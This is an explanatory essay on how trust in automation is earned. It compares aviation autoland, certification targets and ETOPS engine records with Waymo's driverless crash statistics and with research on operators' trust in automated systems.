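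The VC10 never got that far in airline service. It received Category II certification in 1969, and BOAC was happy with the system's accuracy, but the autopilots kept disconnecting when nothing dangerous was happening. Engineers made many modifications, and it took too long to find out whether each one had worked. In 1973 British Airways, which was absorbing BOAC, removed the automatic landing facility. Lumsden thinks one of the main reasons was almost certainly that the VC10 rarely needed it. Fog was uncommon at many of its African and Asian destinations, whereas the Tridents flew to European cities where fog often caused trouble.

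Automatic landings are still uncommon. Lazarus (2026), in *AI in medicine vs. aviation*, puts them at less than 1% of all landings, though he gives no source. Pilots can usually see the runway well enough to land by hand, and not every airport, crew or wind is suitable for an automatic landing. In the United States, each airline also needs permission for Category III landings, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants by amending the airline's specifications (FAA, *Criteria for Approval of Category III Landing Weather Minima*). If 1% of the 35.2 million jet flights in 2025 ended in an automatic landing, there were about 350,000 such landings. At this rate, the 30 million landings needed to demonstrate the Board's target would still take about 85 years.

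### The worse the outcome, the rarer it must be

US and European regulators now apply numerical targets to all the important systems on an airliner. They sort possible failures by their worst likely effect and permit the severe ones much less often:

| Effect of the failure | Highest permitted rate per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin, perhaps with injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
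| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The evidence needed to trust an autopilot depends on its job. If it disconnects in clear air at cruising height, the crew have a little more to do, but if it disconnects 50 feet above a runway in fog, everyone aboard could die.

The billion-hour figure, which no test flight could verify, came from a rough calculation. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident caused by system faults in 10 million hours. They then assumed, fairly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally among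 them, which limited each failure to once in a billion hours.

Engineers show that a design complies by using the measured failure rates of its parts to calculate how often dangerous combinations of failures will occur. Regulators also reject any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however improbable it seems. This rule helps protect against errors in the calculation but does not remove them. *Safety Report on the Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes* (2006), from the US accident investigators at the NTSB, followed four crash investigations that had each raised questions about how the FAA certified aircraft.

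### How twin-engine airliners earned the oceans

The clearest example of a machine gaining authority through its service record is the airliner engine, not the autopilot. If a twin-engine airliner loses one engine over an ocean, it has to reach an airport on the other. US rules originally kept such aircraft within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport, which ruled out the most direct routes across the Atlantic. From 1985, under a scheme known as ETOPS (extended-range twin-engine operations), the FAA allowed airlines with sufficiently reliable engines to fly up to 120 minutes away, and from 1988 up to 180. Some twin-engine aircraft are now approved for at least 330 minutes.

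Regulators mainly look at how often engines of a given type shut down in flight across the world's fleet. The table shows the approximate standards and a simple calculation of how often both engines would fail. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and, pessimistically, that the first engine always fails at the most distant permitted point.

| Permitted flying time to an airport | Highest shutdown rate | Both engines fail before landing |
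|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1 in 20,000 engine-hours | Once in 100 million flight hours |
| 180 minutes | 1 in 50,000 engine-hours | Once in 420 million flight hours |
| 330 minutes | 1 in 100,000 engine-hours | Once in 910 million flight hours |

For 180 minutes, either of the two engines can fail first, each at a rate of 1 in 50,000 per hour, and the other can then fail at the same rate during the next three hours. Multiplying 2/50,000 by 3/50,000 gives about 1 in 420 million. The permitted time nearly triples from the first row to the last, but the calculated risk falls to a ninth because the calculation multiplies the shutdown rate by itself.

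This works because single engine shutdowns are common enough to count and seldom kill anyone. A hundred twin-engine aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would log 800,000 engine-hours and have about 16 shutdowns at the rate required for 180 minutes. Regulators can therefore detect that reliability is getting worse within a year or so, long before a double failure becomes likely.

Some problems could still stop both engines, so airlines that fly these routes generally avoid having the same mechanic do the same job on both during one visit. In 2018 the FAA cut the limit for some Boeing 787s from 330 minutes to 140 because compressor blades in their Rolls-Royce engines could crack during a long spell at high power. When one engine shuts down, the other has to run that way. The first failure would therefore have made the second more likely, and multiplying the engines' ordinary failure rates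 would have understated the risk of losing both.

*A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017), from the US research nonprofit MITRE, proposes treating autonomous systems in a similar way, with operators constraining them tightly at first and relaxing the constraints as confidence grows. The comparison is useful, but it fits some machines better than others. An engine type's record is informative because the design stays much the same for years and its small failures resemble the dangerous ones. Software that changes every month, or that has few minor failures before a serious one, would produce a less informative record.

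### Are more automated airliners safer?

Airbus sorts jet airliners into four generations, mainly by cockpit technology. The rates below are ten-year averages. Airbus counts an accident as fatal if it kills or seriously injures at least one person.

| Generation and first year of service | Characteristic technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Aircraft destroyed or beyond repair per million flights | Ten years ending |
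|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1952) | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 | 4.48 | About 1981 |
| 2 (1964) | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | 3.24 | About 2008 |
| 3 (1980) | Electronic displays and flight management computers | 0.14 | 0.44 | 2025 |
| 4 (1988) | Electronic flight controls that limit dangerous manoeuvres | 0.04 | 0.10 | 2025 |

Automation explains only part of the very large fall from the first generation to the fourth. The first two rows describe earlier decades, and by 2025 airlines also had more dependable engines, better radar and better-trained crews. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology. Its generations are also an imperfect measure of automation, because the Trident and the VC10, which pioneered automatic landing, are both in generation 1.

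Comparing generations 3 and 4 is fairer, since both rates cover the same ten years. The newer aircraft had between a quarter and a third as many fatal accidents per flight. But they may have belonged to different airlines, flown different routes and received better maintenance. Airbus acknowledges a further problem with comparing the rates of destroyed aircraft, which is that old aircraft are worth less, so an airline may write one off for damage it would repair on a new one.

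Airbus has an interest in the result because its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. It puts the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, in generation 3. It also leaves out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, until investigators establish the cause. These choices do not explain the whole gap, but generation 4 has had so few fatal accidents that one more would noticeably raise its rate. Those jets made about 21 million flights in 2025 and fewer in most earlier years, so a rate of 0.04 per million flights over the decade means fewer than ten fatal accidents.

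A technology's effect on safety is easier to judge from the kinds of accident it should prevent. Flight computers in generation 4 aircraft can block commands that would stall the aircraft or roll it too far. Fatal accidents in which the crew lost control in flight were 91% less frequent in generation 4 than in generation 3, and Airbus' *Accident Rates* records none for generation 4 in the last decade. Better airports or newer seats are less likely to explain a drop concentrated in these accidents, though pilot training could still account for some of it.

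Crews still in control of an undamaged aircraft flew it into the ground or water 87% less often in generation 3 aircraft than in generation 2. Airbus credits navigation displays and terrain warnings. A terrain warning tells the pilot to climb but does not fly the aircraft, so part of this improvement came from giving pilots better information. Airbus averages these crash rates over 1958 to 2025, so the older generation's figure includes more flying from more dangerous decades.

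### Why people can believe the numbers

In the United States, aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of any accident and of certain serious incidents, so airlines cannot choose which crashes to disclose. Airliners carry recorders that store flight data and cockpit sound, so investigators do not have to rely on survivors' memories or the manufacturer's account. Airbus could calculate its accident rates because it had official accident reports and databases of flights. Outsiders lack such data for most driverless fleets.

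The NTSB neither certifies aircraft nor runs an airline, and it can criticise those who do, as it did in its report on the FAA. It also reports what happened in a crash separately from why it happened. In May 2026 an air ambulance crashed in New Mexico, killing all four people aboard. Weitering (2026) explains in *NTSB Prelim Report Notes GPS Jamming in King Air Crash* that the preliminary report mentioned jamming but did not connect it or any other factor to the crash. The NTSB usually publishes a probable cause within two years. The delay is frustrating, but it makes the first plausible explanation less likely to enter the record unchallenged.

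Investigators also want to know about mistakes that nearly caused accidents, and the people who made them may be the only witnesses. Aviation therefore tries to maintain a "just culture", in which staff can report honest mistakes without punishment but remain answerable for recklessness. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the practices that medicine has borrowed from aviation. Voluntary reports are good at revealing hazards but are a poor measure of how common they are, because a doubling in reports may mean that a problem has become twice as common or that more pilots have started reporting it.

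### The first emergency landing without a pilot's help

Private aircraft often fly with a single pilot, and the passengers may not know how to land. Garmin, a US maker of navigation equipment, designed Emergency Autoland for these aircraft. When anyone aboard presses a button, the system chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. It can also start automatically if the pilot stops responding. The FAA first certified it in 2020, and by June 2026 it was on more than 2,000 aircraft, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026).

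The standards for automatic landing on airliners require two or three copies of the important equipment, but Garmin did not have to meet all of them. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that Garmin thought those standards would make its system too expensive. The company argued that a flight whose pilot has collapsed is already likely to end in disaster. The FAA and its European counterpart generally agreed, although neither the FAA nor Garmin would say which requirements the regulators had relaxed.

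The argument makes sense for an aircraft with nobody able to fly it. If the system failed in one landing out of 1,000, it would still save almost everyone who would otherwise have died. But if two healthy pilots would crash only once in 100,000 landings, handing over to the same system would make their landing 100 times more dangerous.

On 20 December 2025, a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers when it suddenly lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency systems started automatically. The aircraft broadcast a radio message that its pilot was incapacitated, flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed safely. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) called this the first activation of Autoland in service.

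Neither pilot was incapacitated. Their company, Buffalo River Aviation, said that they deliberately left the system on because they faced cloud, mountains, ice and an unexplained loss of pressure. They monitored it and were ready to take over. They were presumably more likely to make a mistake than on an ordinary day, so relying on the system may have been wise, but there are no figures to check this. One successful landing in one attempt rules out, at 95% confidence, only a failure rate above 95%, so the case for the system still rests almost entirely on Garmin's tests and analysis.

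The pilots also had less information than a supervisor would want. The approved flight manual supplement did not mention that the system cannot abandon a landing and try again, and the pilots could not change radio frequency without cancelling the system. Garmin had spent less time considering what a conscious pilot would need, and a company executive told The Air Current that it was learning from the event. The FAA said it was investigating. Pilots may break almost any rule when an emergency requires it, but the manual limits the system to emergencies caused by a pilot's incapacitation. The first landing in the system's service record therefore happened outside the conditions assumed when it was approved.

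## What does the record of driverless cars show so far?

Garmin's emergency system has made one landing in service, whereas driverless cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, accounts for nearly all the miles that outsiders can check. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to its safety data page. The company calculates that they were in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance. IIHS, the insurers' research body, counted every crash that a person would normally report to the police and found 68% fewer. Both figures can be right, because they cover different crashes and compare Waymo with different groups of human drivers.

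### Building a human benchmark

Comparing a driverless fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers requires a crash count and a mileage for each, and almost every choice about what to count changes the result. Waymo's crash data come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The human figures come from police records and official traffic estimates.

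Most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless car company counts every crash involving one of its cars, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or 1.9 per million, counts crashes rather than vehicles. A driverless fleet with the same rate would look average against that figure, although its cars would be crashing about 40% less often than human-driven cars.

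The crashes being compared also have to be equally severe. Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), mentions a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers report far fewer such minor incidents. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, and it adjusts the human benchmark for injury crashes that are never reported to police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. Without this adjustment, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. Waymo does not adjust the benchmarks for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

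Comparisons with human drivers must also account for where the cars drive, because people crash more often in dense parts of a city. Suppose that human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their city-wide average is then 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does four-fifths of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 5.2. If it crashed 2.8 times per million miles, it would match the city-wide average but crash 46% less often than people driving the same mix of streets. Waymo weights its benchmark this way, using only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It cannot adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night, because the official traffic figures are annual averages.

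The benchmark reflects how people actually drive, including when they are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating this average doesn't make a fleet safe. A sober, attentive driver might also do much better than average, but nobody can calculate the crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough to involve the police in its first million driverless miles. That count is too small to show much about the fleet's collision rate, because a fleet averaging anywhere from 0.2 to 7 such collisions per million miles could plausibly have had two.

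By January 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, the company's peer-reviewed analysis, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) sorted crashes into 11 types and compared the rate of each with the rate for human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those causing injury were 96% less frequent, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data) of 87% to 99%, and those setting off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%).

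Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle were also significantly rarer, and no type was significantly more common. But some types of crash are so rare that even a doubling might not have been statistically significant over 56.7 million miles.

Waymo has since updated its figures every few months, using the method that the journal's reviewers examined, but the newer numbers are the company's own. It reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, a 95% reduction, which implies that the benchmark predicted 58 and three happened. If the benchmark is right, a count that small is compatible with a true reduction of anything from 85% to 99%.

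At the end of 2025, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over 170.7 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer once the cars had passed 220 million. The December figures also imply three crashes. The rise from 92% to 95% therefore comes from 100 million further miles in which human drivers would have had about 20 serious crashes and Waymo's cars apparently had none. That is a good result, but the count could still rise because Waymo takes injury severity from police reports and lists a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the report.

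Waymo called the data "unequivocal" when it announced the latest figures, and claimed that at least 841 people had avoided injury. This number is the difference between the 183 injury crashes that happened and the about 1,024 expected from the benchmark. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the expected number would be about 696 and the difference 513. The benefit is large either way, but 841 is an estimate that depends on the benchmark.

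### An outside count

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 company reports of crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Many reports described the same event, leaving 977 separate events. The researchers excluded about a quarter of these because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving it, or there was no real crash. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if it had involved an ordinary car, without expensive sensors or a well-known company's name on it. They answered yes for 80 and maybe for another 79. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of these 159 crashes.

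| City | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | About 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

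The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. We can learn very little from the Austin result, since one fewer crash would have put Waymo's rate there 48% below the human rate. The San Francisco result probably understates the benefit, because the human rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars stayed roughly within the city, where the streets are denser.

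Whether a reasonable person would report a dent is a matter of judgement, and the researchers deliberately counted every "maybe" against the cars. Only 25 of the 64 crashes were ones a person would clearly have reported. If the researchers had counted just those, Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower than the human rate.

One of the study's checks suggests a smaller reduction. Companies had noted police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers considered not worth reporting, 42% of those they were unsure about and 68% of those they considered clearly worth reporting. If those proportions hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of their crashes, and the reduction would be only 59%. That figure probably understates the reduction, because an officer may stop beside a stranded robotaxi without filing a crash report.

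IIHS paid for the study and its researchers made their own judgements, but they relied on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies for descriptions of the crashes. Nearly all of those descriptions were partly redacted. Two of the three researchers had also worked with several authors of Waymo's studies to write guidelines for such comparisons. IIHS released the paper before peer review.

### Why the estimates differ

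Most of the gap between 68% and 95% disappears when both analyses count the same kind of crash. The table's counts for Waymo's own analysis are calculated from the percentages it publishes.

| Source | Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271 million miles | Serious injury or death | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Waymo, 271 million miles | Any injury | 183 | 82% fewer |
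| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Any injury | 14 | 81% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Any that a person would report | 64 | 68% fewer |

Waymo's cars seem to avoid severe crashes more successfully than minor ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on the types of crash that driverless cars have, cites an earlier Waymo study with the same pattern. Over 7.1 million miles, that study found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. A plausible reason is that driverless cars have few violent collisions because they never speed and have no drunk drivers, but other cars still bump into them at traffic lights.

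The Waymo and IIHS analyses agree closely on injuries partly by luck. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, is two and a half times the IIHS figure of 1.49 because it corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy streets. Waymo also counts more of its own crashes, including any in which somebody alleged a minor injury, while IIHS left out crashes that most people wouldn't have reported. Both the human rate and Waymo's rate are therefore higher in the company's analysis, by about the same factor.

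In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, about five times the IIHS benchmark of 1.27. Waymo's current injury rate there is 0.67, which is 90% below its own benchmark but only 47% below the IIHS one. The IIHS figure includes suburbs where the cars didn't go, and Waymo's depends on a model of how crash risk varies across the city, so the true benchmark may well lie between them. A comparison deliberately unfair to Waymo, using its broad count of its own injury crashes and the lower IIHS benchmark for all cities, still gives a 55% reduction. The size of Waymo's advantage is uncertain, but only a much larger error would remove it.

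Another complication is that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate without making the driving any better. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its crashes in which airbags deployed were also 82% rarer.

However, the crash rate per mile still counts miles driven without passengers. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, to use an illustrative figure, 82% fewer injury crashes per mile would become 64% fewer per mile with a passenger. The rate per mile with a passenger would be the fairer measure for someone choosing between a robotaxi and her own car.

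### Whose fault?

All the figures so far count crashes involving a Waymo car, regardless of who caused them. In many, the Waymo did little or nothing to cause the crash. In August 2026, a driver in Denver ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and police cited the driver for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). In the IIHS sample, other vehicles hit a Waymo from behind in 13 two-vehicle crashes, and a Waymo hit another vehicle from behind in two. Per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers do. Other drivers ran into them 40% less often, though this difference might be due to chance.

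Teoh and colleagues thought the Waymo car was or might have been the main contributor to ten of the 64 crashes. That is 0.2 crashes per million miles over Waymo's 50 million miles. If each crash between human drivers has one main contributor and involves the national average of 1.8 vehicles, people cause about 2.3 reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate is about 91% lower. This calculation is rough, but studies of insurance claims give a similar answer.

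Liability insurance pays for harm that the insured party is responsible for, so claims follow fault more closely than crash counts do. Researchers from Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, first studied claims over 3.8 million driverless miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers would have had, and no injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the newness of Waymo's vehicles explains little of the gap.

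Waymo helped write these studies, as NBC Bay Area noted. Claims are also an imperfect measure of fault, because a company with video of every crash may be better able than an ordinary driver to discourage a doubtful claim.

### What the record says about deaths

Kalra and Paddock said a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's cars have driven almost that far, 271 million miles, but they have been involved in fatal crashes. Other vehicles played the main part in each of those crashes.

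In January 2025 a car travelling at extreme speed in San Francisco hit another vehicle and pushed it into an empty Waymo stopped in traffic, the company told NBC Bay Area. One person died. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo, and another driver then ran over the rider and fled, according to local reports cited by Boing Boing (2025). In August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo. Police said nobody was at fault, according to *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026).

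The Dallas crash happened after the 271 million miles were completed, so two known deaths occurred within that distance. At the 2013 national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving would have led to about three deaths over the same distance. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer deaths 43% of the time, and a fleet twice as deadly would 7% of the time. With 95% confidence, the fleet's true death rate is between a twelfth of the human rate and nearly two and a half times that rate.

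This comparison is unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once, while a fatal crash between three cars would count against all three. The IIHS data allow a better comparison. In Waymo's cities, human drivers were in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in six fatal crashes. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time. This is mild evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly, but it just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The human figure may also include more driving on fast roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study were on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

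Waymo considers the mileage too small for a separate figure on deaths, and counts deaths together with serious injuries. By its definitions, the San Francisco and Tempe crashes should be two of the three crashes used to calculate the 95% reduction.

These deaths should be counted when comparing Waymo's record with Kalra and Paddock's target, even though no one has blamed the car for any of them, because the target is based on all deaths in human driving, and many of the human drivers in fatal crashes were blameless too. Recording zero deaths would leave Waymo only about 4 million miles short of the target, but the human benchmark would then have to include only deaths for which a driver was responsible, and someone would have to judge human and machine by the same standard. Counting every death in a crash involving the car avoids that judgement. It also keeps a record of crashes in which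 a car was legally blameless but a better driver might have avoided the collision.

Readers can easily mistake a car's involvement in a crash for fault. In July 2026 a woman was critically injured in a crash in Los Angeles. According to Waymo, another car hit a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo vehicle. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) included Waymo's account, while a local news site headlined the same crash *Waymo Critically Injures Driver in Crash* (2026).

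### Dangerous driving without a crash

Crash rates don't include traffic violations that cause no collision. During the 2025–26 school year, Austin's school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, including one in which a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded another six. Waymo updated the software and in December 2025 announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles. A recall of driverless cars can be a software change that doesn't require taking them to a garage.

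In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said every affected car had the new software, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so the incidents don't affect the injury figures, but they do support Littlewood and Strigini's warning that only long operation after a fix can justify confidence in it. Further recalls in 2026 concerned flooded roads and closed sections of highway.

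One of the Austin cases also shows how much the record depends on people. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles, driven by people, also passed the bus.

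Waymo says that remote assistants supply information while the car does the driving, but its crash record still measures how the cars and assistants perform together. If each assistant had to serve many more cars, the record could change even if the software stayed the same.

Eleven days later, a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that the car had braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, and that the company claimed an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The comparison is fair on reaction times, but it doesn't settle whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph past a line of cars when parents were dropping off their children.

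Driverless cars can also do harm when they are stationary. Many robotaxis stopped at junctions during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. A robotaxi that does this, or that blocks a fire engine, could delay help for someone, and crash reports would not record the resulting harm.

The total number of crashes also depends on how many miles are driven, which a rate per mile doesn't show. With an 82% reduction in the injury crash rate, robotaxis could drive five times as many miles as the private cars they replace and still have slightly fewer injury crashes. Robotaxis that replace bus rides or walking might add crashes from the start.

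### Companies that do not publish their miles

Nobody can calculate similar crash rates for Waymo's competitors, because US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Teoh and colleagues found ten reportable crashes involving cars from Zoox, another robotaxi developer, though some of the cars may have had a supervisor aboard. Ten crashes would match Waymo's driverless rate if Zoox's cars had driven 7.8 million miles, the human rate if they had driven 2.5 million, and five times the human rate if they had driven half a million. The lack of mileage data also prevents a fair comparison with Tesla's robotaxis.

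Researchers can study which types of crash each company has, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does for every company that files reports. This can reveal unusual weaknesses, but not how often the cars crash. If rear-end collisions make up a large share of one company's crashes, its cars may have rear-end collisions unusually often, or they may have few crashes of other kinds.

NHTSA also collects reports on crashes involving Level 2 driver assistance, which a person must supervise at all times. IIHS warns that monotony reduces drivers' attention and that many drivers trust these systems too much. Waymo's results are not evidence that Level 2 cars are safe, even those whose makers also hope to sell driverless rides.

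Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report monthly mileage for every location, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately. They also consider their own method unsustainable, because they had to read hundreds of crash descriptions by hand to assess 50 million miles of Waymo's driving. By the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars were covering that distance every three months.

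## When do operators come to rely on automation?

Waymo's record covers hundreds of millions of miles, but people who work alongside a machine rarely judge it by a record that large. A plant operator, pilot or doctor may decide many times a day whether to leave a task to the machine, mostly based on what they have seen it do. Experiments since the early 1990s show that operators' reliance on a machine is only loosely related to its reliability. Their reliance also depends on how the machine fails and how well they think they could do the job themselves.

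### Faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant

In an experiment by Lee and Moray (1992), described in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater. They could control each of the three by hand or leave it on automatic. Each person completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked well and fell sharply after each fault.

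Lee and Moray then fitted an equation in which trust after each trial depends on trust after the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault has occurred. In a made-up example, trust is normally 8, a fault lowers it by 3 points, and each later trial without a fault closes a fifth of the remaining gap. Trust would drop to 5, rise to about 6.5 after three more trials and reach 7.7 after ten. One fault therefore lowers the operator's trust long after the pump is working normally again.

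The real operators' trust did not recover fully. Lee and See suggest this may be because operators who switch to manual control can no longer see how well the automatic controller would have done. Distrust can therefore sustain itself, and two operators with slightly different first impressions can end up with very different levels of trust. One leaves the pump on automatic, sees it work and comes to trust it more, while the other runs it manually and never sees this. Lee and See also report that when a system starts out unreliable and then improves, operators trust it less than its later performance warrants.

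When a fault keeps recurring, trust declines until operators understand it and learn to work around it. Trust can then grow again even though nobody has repaired the machine. In experiments that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error. An operator can correct for a pump that always delivers 10% too little, but she has to watch one that occasionally delivers 3% too much or too little.

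Some later work found that trust recovered more fully. In *The more you know*, Kraus (2019) studied people's first drives in a highly automated car and found that malfunctions lowered trust only temporarily. Trust did not dip among drivers who received more information from the system. However, the participants were new to the technology, and a first drive cannot show how a professional's trust develops over years.

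A simulated plant also differs greatly from a cockpit. *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) adapted Lee and Moray's equation for US Air Force pilots by adding the danger of the situation and a longer memory of past faults. In Lee and Moray's data, looking back more than one trial had not improved the predictions. Raeth and Reising based the longer memory on their reading of other research, so their model is better seen as a proposal about combat pilots than as a finding.

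### Trust compared with self-confidence

An operator who moderately trusts an automatic pump may still prefer to run it by hand if she thinks she can do it better. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tested this in four experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant. A model based on operators' trust, self-confidence and general leaning towards manual or automatic control accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in their use of the three automatic controllers. The model also worked under different fault conditions.

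According to this research, people tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust their own ability. An operator who rates her trust in the automation at 7 and her confidence in her own skill at 8 will probably work by hand. If a bad shift lowers her self-confidence to 5, she will probably switch to automatic, even though the machine has not improved.

People's confidence in themselves is often a poor guide to whether they or the automation would perform better. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, the automation copied each person's behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, yet people still had more confidence in themselves. In another, errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in one they didn't, which was reasonable because drivers who know the streets need the aid less. But experience does not always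 make people prefer manual control. Pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did, and the students were more confident in themselves.

Muir and Moray reported in 1996 that operators of a simulated plant used the automation they trusted and rejected what they distrusted, with a high correlation between trust and use. The operators also monitored trusted automation less, which is efficient when the trust is deserved but may make them slower to notice a new fault. A fault in one controller did not reduce their trust in a similar one that worked independently.

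Some of their other findings are less secure. In their experiment, trust rested first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* that their own earlier attempt to replicate this sequence failed.

Trust and use aren't always closely linked. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviewed studies that measured both and concluded that they are too weakly related for one to serve as a measure of the other. A likely reason is that people often face different choices from those in Muir and Moray's plant. They may follow an aid they hardly trust when they have forgotten an answer, or ignore an excellent one when the task is easy.

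Patton's experiments support the comparison with self-confidence. In a simulated warehouse, people with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more, while making the task harder had no effect on use. In a second task, identifying hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, use differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In a third, how demanding the task felt also influenced use. Workload can therefore lead people to use automation more without any new evidence that it works.

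### False alarms and missed warnings

The overall error rate of a warning system is a poor predictor of how people will treat it, because false alarms and misses affect them differently. False alarms make people slower to respond to the next alarm, and some stop responding. If the system fails to warn them of problems, they distrust its silence and keep checking the underlying instruments themselves.

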